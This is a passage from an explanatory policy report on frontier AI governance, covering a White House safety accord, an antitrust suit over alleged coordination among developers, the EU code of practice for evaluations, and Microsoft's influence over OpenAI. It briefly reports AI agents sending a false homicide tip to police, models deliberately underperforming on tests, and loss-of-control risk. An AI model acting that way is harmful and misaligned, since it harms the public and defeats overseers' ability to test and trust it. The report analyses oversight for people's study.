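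Within hours, Sam Altman wrote that "independent evaluators with employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post. Elon Musk of xAI replied only that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. Neither is reported to have promised the same access.

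In a second essay, from November, Amodei explains why a rival would copy a safety practice without being obliged to. He recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this often has good effects. But he argues that a candidate who wants to look like a good fit for Anthropic may praise the practice insincerely, which gives other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic leads its rivals to speed up by building ever stronger models to set an example.

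There is less public evidence about what followed. In October, Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators, and OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research gives Apollo far more access than an ordinary customer has, but it is unclear whether it amounts to an employee's access.

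The value of that access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff need written rules on what staff may tell them, because cautious employees will otherwise say little.

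### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, is 308 words long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the people who signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

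The accord contains four commitments, described in its text as layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In the table, alignment means how far a model acts as its developer intends.

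| Layer | Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
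| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. An early start may be useful if the auditor helps find gaps in the standards, but an auditor that helps write them would later be checking its own work.

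The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that the companies will also meet to "establish standards and best practices". Until those meetings produce standards, the accord gives the companies a common structure for oversight but no common test. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no single auditor for all six companies and prescribes no single method of testing. Two companies could both comply even if one's auditor spent a day reading policies and the other's spent three months trying to break the controls.

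The four layers also keep the findings inside each company. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the commitments do not require the company to publish the findings or share them with the government or the other signatories. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to a police website in Philadelphia, the White House called notification and remediation "not optional". The accord's commitments cover remediation but not notification.

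The accord also sets no penalty. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another, since their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has long treated a company's false public claims about its own practices as deception. The commission could bring a case against a signatory that told customers an independent auditor checked its controls when none did, but it would have a much harder time against one that had hired a lenient auditor.

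### Arguments over self-policing

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was no substitute for hard law and left companies a lot of freedom. He also pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks. A board committee that meets every few months could learn of a failed control after the company had already released the next model.

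Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued that internal teams and hired evaluators are both open to undue pressure. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. Embedded evaluators who are free to publish are somewhat better protected, because the company cannot hide their conclusions by ending the relationship. But the accord leaves out this protection, so an auditor could meet its requirements at Anthropic or OpenAI without having the rights those two companies promised in September.

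Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the FTC, compared the accord unfavourably with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Those included specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports. She also said that self-regulation of this kind has consistently failed. Her comparison of the texts is fair, but the Biden commitments have a more mixed record than her conclusion suggests. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, a 2024 review found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, which companies could work on privately, and less on public reports about what models can do. It is also unclear how much of this work companies would have done without the pledge. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises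 under the next president, only some said yes.

Zuckerberg made the best argument for the accord, calling it a significant step because the head of every major American laboratory had accepted internal controls and several layers of audit. He and Huang had reportedly opposed new regulation, so the accord brought in companies that stricter proposals had not. It may also make legislation easier, because its text states that turning the steps into law may one day make sense. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the same principles.

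In terms of the earlier two-developer games, the accord could make each company more confident that the others are careful, if the audits are good and the companies learn each other's results. But it adds almost nothing to what a company can expect to lose by rushing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The suit predates the accord and concerns the companies' response to Amodei's essay.

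The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, mainly through the public statements of 12 September. According to the plaintiffs, as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals improve their models more slowly than competition would have made them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The Indian Express illustrates the difference with four carmakers that each decide to add a safety feature before the next model, and four that agree not to make faster cars for several years.

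The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Under American law, a court can infer one from what companies say and do, even without a signed document. But rivals may lawfully watch one another and make similar choices. Altman promised to copy the evaluators and agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", but he didn't name a speed, a date or a model that OpenAI would hold back. Musk's three words are even weaker evidence of a commitment.

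The plaintiffs also rely on earlier contacts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination to a July 2026 statement, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The Indian Express attributes that statement to senior employees of several laboratories, and employees who sign a public letter do not necessarily commit their employers. It may be more useful to the plaintiffs that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been talking with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. But those talks could have covered test methods and incident reports without touching the pace of development.

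Later events could support either side. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed some of their work, which the plaintiffs could present as evidence that the agreement was in effect. The companies could reply that each was dealing with its own incidents. They could also cite OpenAI's statement that it stopped without knowing what standards others applied, which would make it an unlikely member of a working cartel.

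The harm may be just as hard to prove. Subscribers would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and what that difference was worth. Damages could still be large, because a successful private plaintiff in an American antitrust case normally recovers three times the loss. If, for illustration, 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for a year and the agreement reduced the value of the service by 10%, each would have lost $24. The total loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Any one defendant can be liable for the full amount.

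The four companies had not responded to the allegations by the day after the filing. No established news organisation appears to have reported a ruling by early December, so the claims remain allegations and no judge is known to have accepted the proposed class. In late October, Crowell & Moring referred to antitrust "suits", in the plural, over the alleged coordination.

### Output limits and test methods in antitrust law

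The relevant statute, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any agreement restrains somebody, so courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. They automatically treat some agreements as unreasonable, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by explaining their reasons, unless it is part of some wider cooperation that needs it.

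Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible or giving buyers information they lacked. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

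An agreement to improve products more slowly is close to a limit on output, even if no company sells fewer subscriptions. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt, so the court never ruled on the merits. Still, the government treated an agreement on the pace of innovation as a restraint of trade. The case also illustrates one reason for prohibiting such agreements, which is that companies could use them to delay safety equipment.

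AI developers would reply that their purpose is to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the people who used the buildings. Without deciding whether that was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a court may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition but not whether competition itself is good. The subscribers' complaint applies the same principle to AI, claiming that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

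An AI disaster might be far worse than a collapsed bridge. This is a strong reason for Congress to make an exception, but the 1978 decision gives judges little room to make one themselves. The developers might do better with an argument about competition, namely that a serious accident would destroy customers' trust in every company, so a short pause preserves the market in which they compete. No AI developer appears to have tested this argument in court, and a judge might see it as the engineers' defence in different words.

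Antitrust law treats rules on how to test a product more leniently because they can help buyers compare products. But a safety standard can exclude a competitor, as happened in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many American states and cities adopted as law. Indian Head, which made plastic tubing for electrical wires, asked the association to approve the tubing. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

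Companies that jointly lobby a legislature are generally immune from antitrust claims, and the steel makers sought the same immunity. The Supreme Court refused because the steel makers had captured a private body in which they had a commercial interest. The Court also said that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result. A committee of developers with closed models would therefore run a serious antitrust risk if it wrote a test that openly published models could not pass for reasons unrelated to danger. The French developer Mistral has already accused some incumbents of supporting regulation "designed to favour them over competitors".

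Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's work on standards under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss. In the invented example, that would reduce an award against the body from $720 million to $240 million.

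To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and work by consensus. The planned AI authority might meet these conditions if it admits smaller developers and hears their objections, but private meetings of the accord's six signatories would not. The act protects only the organisation, so a member company that behaved as the steel makers did would still face triple damages. The protection also does not cover using a standards meeting to fix prices or divide the market.

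### Four possible agreements

The table ranks four hypothetical agreements between large developers from least to most legal risk. The rankings are based on the cases above, and none is certain.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared test method.** Members use the same tasks, harness and scoring for cyber attack, publish the method, and decide separately how to respond to the results | Rule of reason, with a strong defence | Low |
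| **Exchange of results.** Members privately tell one another how their unreleased models scored | Rule of reason; depends on the details exchanged | Low to moderate |
| **Common release condition.** No member releases a model above an agreed cyber threshold until an outside assessor finds that its safeguards resist a set list of attacks | Probably rule of reason; depends on the evidence and who writes the condition | Moderate to high |
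| **Joint release delay.** No member releases a more capable model for six months | Possibly automatic condemnation; a weak defence under the rule of reason | Very high |

The shared method leaves every company free to decide what to release and when, and gives customers scores they can compare. The main danger, as in *Allied Tube*, is that the members choose tasks or a harness that makes a competitor look worse. Publishing drafts and answering outside comments would reduce that risk.

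Developers who exchange results can warn each other about a dangerous ability before more models acquire it, but they can also reveal their commercial plans. If OpenAI learns that Google's next model is weak and months from release, OpenAI can compete less hard. Members could reduce this risk by giving the results to an independent body that passes on only what other developers need to protect themselves. Members should not share launch dates or prices at all.

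The release condition limits what companies may sell, but it leaves them a reason to compete. A developer that builds good safeguards in two weeks can release in two weeks, while a slower rival must wait. Under the joint delay, both would wait equally long. A court might therefore accept a condition that was based on solid evidence about attacks and that any competent developer could meet. If the members knew that nobody could meet it for six months, it would look much more like the joint delay.

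The same reasoning applies to Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A limit would resemble the release condition if developers could pass it by showing that their safeguards were adequate. It would be closer to the joint delay if everyone had to stop there until researchers reached some general milestone.

This ranking is a problem for developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, because a plaintiff would attack the binding limit and the penalty that those developers need. The legal position is different when a government imposes the limit. A company that runs a test because European Union law requires it has made no agreement with its rivals.

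### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei and Altman disagree about whether to wait for permission. Amodei wrote that the US government does not need to take part in talks between laboratories but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need an antitrust exemption before starting. Claims Journal reports that Lehane took the same position three days later and cited airlines as an industry where competitors help one another with safety.

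Altman and Amodei may be talking about different agreements. Altman was describing work that needs no exemption and gives the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, such as admitting evaluators. Amodei also wants companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, which Infobae reports he called legally challenging. Based on the cases above, Altman is probably right that shared tests need no exemption, and Amodei is probably right that joint limits on pace are legally challenging. A waiver might still help with tests, since even a weak lawsuit is expensive and a cautious company lawyer may advise against attending the meeting.

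The accord doesn't provide the waiver. It commits the companies to regular meetings on standards, which Crowell & Moring warn "may raise antitrust concerns". The president's signature doesn't remove these concerns, because only Congress can exempt companies from a statute. In a similar case, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price. They argued that federal officials had known of the plan and gone along with it. The Supreme Court answered that unofficial approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for obtaining it.

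If companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, the department can publish a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. A favorable letter is less than an exemption. It would reassure members of a testing consortium about the government's current intentions, but it would not stop subscribers from suing.

Congress has also created a stronger procedure that might fit, in section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors that serves national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement with a smaller effect on competition would serve the purpose, and the government must supervise the meetings. Officials used the procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.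 No such finding or supervision appears in the published accounts of the accord.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption specific to AI that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Claims Journal reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September, but that any AI measure had little chance of passing before the end of the year. If enacted, the exemption would protect much of the exchange of results in the table. As reported, it covers only information sharing, so a common release condition or a joint delay would remain as risky as before.

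## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

EU law already requires developers that sell their models in the European Union to test for dangerous capabilities, with or without an agreement among them. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. But the Act is vague about how to run an evaluation, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted. The code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives much more detail to companies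 that choose to follow it.

### Who held the pen

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, chose 13 independent experts to write the code. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts produced drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports 427 submissions to an early consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, and developers also met the experts in separate workshops.

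Both sides complained about the balance of influence over the code. According to Euronews (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that other participants could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the work. A lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the rules overly prescriptive and described the working groups as led by civil society.

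Some of the changes suited the companies, although their access does not prove that they influenced the code. The experts had planned to attach key performance indicators, some of them numerical, to the code's measures so that the AI Office could track how well a company was meeting them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators. Whistleblower protection had its own commitment in the second draft, but in the final chapter it is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. The experts also wanted a simpler document, so lobbying may not explain every cut.

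The duty to use outside evaluators survived more pressure. The second draft made it a separate commitment, headed "External risk assessment". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft much weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from this duty. In the same month the think tank interface (2025) described mandatory assessment before deployment as "fiercely contested". The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported later talk of removing the requirement altogether, but the final code kept it in an appendix, with two exemptions.

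### What a signatory must test

The final text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

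A company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. It runs lighter tests throughout development and a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. The table shows what the code specifies and what it leaves to the company.

| Part of the assessment | Common rule | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | At least match the skill of likely attackers and the tools that customers will have | Prompts, harness and number of attempts |
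| Testing | Qualified staff, enough computing power, and usually at least 20 business days | Tasks and scoring |
| Thresholds | Measurable levels of capability for each of the four risks, including one the model has not reached | Where each level lies |
| Safety margin | Allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and failed safeguards | Size of the margin |
| Decision | Do not continue developing, selling or using a model whose risks are unacceptable | What counts as acceptable |

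Under the elicitation rule, a test without a memory tool does not meet the standard if customers will use the model with one. For safety tests, this supports OpenAI's side of the dispute over which harness gave GPT-6 Astra a fair score on puzzle games. Testers must also use techniques that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming.

Many of these duties require the "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company that keeps last year's methods while its rivals find better ones could therefore fall below the standard. But the code doesn't list current methods, so a company and the AI Office may disagree about which ones qualify.

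Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyber attack, but the code's threshold rule requires Anthropic, as a signatory, to give the AI Office a framework with measurable levels for that risk. The code also covers more than Google's framework, because it requires Google to find the risks of development and internal use acceptable too, though by its own criteria.

### When outsiders must test, and what they may publish

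The company must have outside evaluators test the model, in addition to its own testing, unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else may suggest that it is more dangerous. This exemption sensibly avoids repeating a long assessment for a small variant.

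The second exemption applies if the company searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company can then go ahead, but it must treat the missing outside test as an extra source of uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that few organisations can do the work, so this exemption could become a large loophole.

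An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially or operationally. The White House accord sets no such test for auditors. After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to one with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for what they publish if they follow the code's conditions. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

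Evaluators who test models before release have weaker protection. They are supposed to control the publication of their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The code might therefore still permit a contract as restrictive as METR's with OpenAI.

### What the AI Office receives

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives all the evaluation results that bear on them. It must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. A reader can sometimes use the samples to spot a broken tool or a faulty grader that wouldn't be visible from a score, as OpenAI's staff did when they read Claude's replies in 2025.

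The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version first. A company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. A company has five days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cyber breach, and two days if the model disrupted critical infrastructure. If an agent scanned an outside network without causing damage, the scan would probably count as a near miss. The company would not have to file an incident report, but might have to revise its Model Report.

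The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

### Signing, signing in part and refusing

Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models.

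Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing does not give immunity, and the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

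xAI signed only the safety chapter. It can rely on the code for its safety duties, but must find another way to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act and prove it by other means, which the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says may take more time and effort. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not on the September 2026 list either, must do the same if they offer covered models in the EU.

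So a company that rejects the code still has a duty to test. The voluntary commitments that American developers made at the White House had no such duty behind them. The duty also gives Meta less reason to stay outside the code, since refusing frees it only from the code's particular methods.

### The code and the standards meant to replace it

The code describes one way to meet the Act's binding duties. Harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to take over later, and the code's second draft described it as a possible bridge until the EU adopts them. According to a call for participants from the European Commission (2024), a company that follows a published standard should gain a "presumption of conformity" once the AI Office judges the standard suitable. The authorities would then start by assuming that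 the company complies, which is stronger protection than the code offers.

The standards bodies have not finished this work. Article 55 of the Act already requires evaluations that use standardised protocols and tools, but the code leaves each company to choose its own. A useful standard would have to specify details such as the exact task versions, the sampling settings and how to treat cheating.

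### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have a longer transition period for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

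For a large developer, the largest possible fine, 3% of annual turnover, is about 11 days of sales. If the developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of being fined, its expected loss is at most about one day's sales. A company that expects an early release to win many customers might accept that. Losing the European market for several months would usually cost far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

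The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

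In October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the companies included Chinese ones, and says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more precise because it separates the two sets. No breach finding or fine had become public by early December.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, analyses how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their boards, executives and other staff under the code, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for elicitation and scoring would do more to make evaluations comparable.

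### Whether the evaluations have become comparable

There is little public evidence that the code has made developers' safety standards more alike. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the full code, but more than a year later their own safety frameworks still differ in how they treat cyber attacks. The frameworks they submit to the AI Office may be more alike, but outsiders cannot compare the unredacted versions.

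Outside reviewers have used the code to compare methods. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared the disclosures of eight developers, including three Chinese ones, with the code's elicitation rule. Its entries include cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests scored over five attempts. These details show how hard a company tried to elicit a model's capabilities, but they don't make the scores comparable if the tasks or the number of attempts differ.

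The code may also have changed less than its length suggests, because it drew heavily on existing practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this point about the third draft. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work aligned with the code. Such a document helps a regulator find the relevant evidence, but a company can write one without changing any of its tests.

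### Standardising procedure and standardising results

The main objection to the code is that it standardizes procedure, meaning the steps companies take and what they record, much more than results. If results were standardized, the same model would receive the same verdict whoever tested it.

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models. A allows ten attempts per task, scores 60% on its cyber test, and has set its threshold at 70%. B allows one attempt, scores 45%, and has set its threshold at 40%. A releases its model as it is, while B adds safeguards. Both could comply with the code if each had good reasons for its method and threshold. Customers would see that B's model had crossed a threshold and A's had not, and might wrongly conclude that A's was safer.

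Defenders of the code can reply that common procedures make such differences visible. A and B must each describe their attempts, scoring and thresholds to the AI Office, which can ask A why its threshold is so high. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly, whereas a duty to match real attackers becomes more demanding as attackers improve. Companies can also share procedures more widely than they do now. For example, METR (2025) has published a model framework based on the code, including evaluation standards, that any developer may copy. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to help them apply the code consistently and could agree on common methods.

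This reply is convincing only if the AI Office compares the reports and challenges weak ones. It has some help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It could also run one private set of cyber tasks on every covered model, which would produce comparable results without any agreement among rivals. But Mondaq describes the AI Office's own evaluations as an escalation when a company's information is insufficient, so they may remain rare. And if the results stayed confidential, a developer deciding whether to rush a release would still have to guess how careful its rivals had been.

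## Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Unlike a regulator, which can demand a developer's test results by law, an investor has only the rights it negotiates. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor during the partnership's first years, supplied its computing power and sold its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Most of the rights it obtained were commercial, but one arrangement, the joint Deployment Safety Board, dealt directly with safety. Microsoft committed the best-known breach of the board's rules.

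### What Microsoft obtained for its money

*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the fullest public account of the contracts up to January 2025, though the published version omits many commercial details. The table draws on this decision and the companies' later announcements. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

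| Agreement | Ownership and governance | Computing power | Technology and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion invested; right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Microsoft alone may sell technology from the partnership |
| March 2021 | Further sum, not published; same right to a director | Exclusive supplier | OpenAI may sell some of it too |
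| January 2023 | $10 billion invested; no right to a director | Exclusive until January 2025, then first refusal on new capacity | Exclusive licence, with exceptions that include AGI |
| October 2025 | Stake of about 27% | No first refusal; OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion more of Azure services | Licence to models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Remains a major shareholder | Remains the primary cloud partner | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI may sell on any cloud |

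Microsoft's formal power over the board shrank as its investment grew. It never used its right to appoint a director, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Its voting rights were limited to the protections typical for a financial investor. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit. TechCentral reported that the observer could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on matters such as the choice of directors. An observer might learn of a worrying test result before the public did and still be unable to delay a release. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.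 These meetings give Microsoft a weaker right to information than the seat did, because OpenAI can choose what to present.

OpenAI, not Microsoft, held the power to stop a release on safety grounds. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a progress report for the Paris AI summit that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the company's April 2025 framework, a group of senior OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the decision.

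OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made keeping that promise his first safety demand during the 2019 negotiations. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reports that Amodei then found a clause allowing Microsoft to block any merger by OpenAI, and that he considered most of the charter betrayed. According to the same report, Sam Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The veto gave Microsoft a say over one way of keeping the promise, though OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging with it.

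### Influence short of control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. A controlling interest gives full legal control. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy in practice. Material influence is the ability to affect that policy without determining it, for example by vetoing a proposal. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the marketplace, including its strategy and commercial aims.

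The law sets no exact boundary between the last two levels. Officials look at votes and board seats, and at whether a company depends so heavily on a lender, customer or supplier that that party can shape its decisions. A partner without a board seat can therefore have material influence.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In a later submission, OpenAI described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, which the published decision doesn't name, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

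The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft's position as a supplier of computing power was an important source of that influence. It had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Yet OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests by raising money from other investors and launching a version of ChatGPT for businesses that competed for Microsoft's customers.

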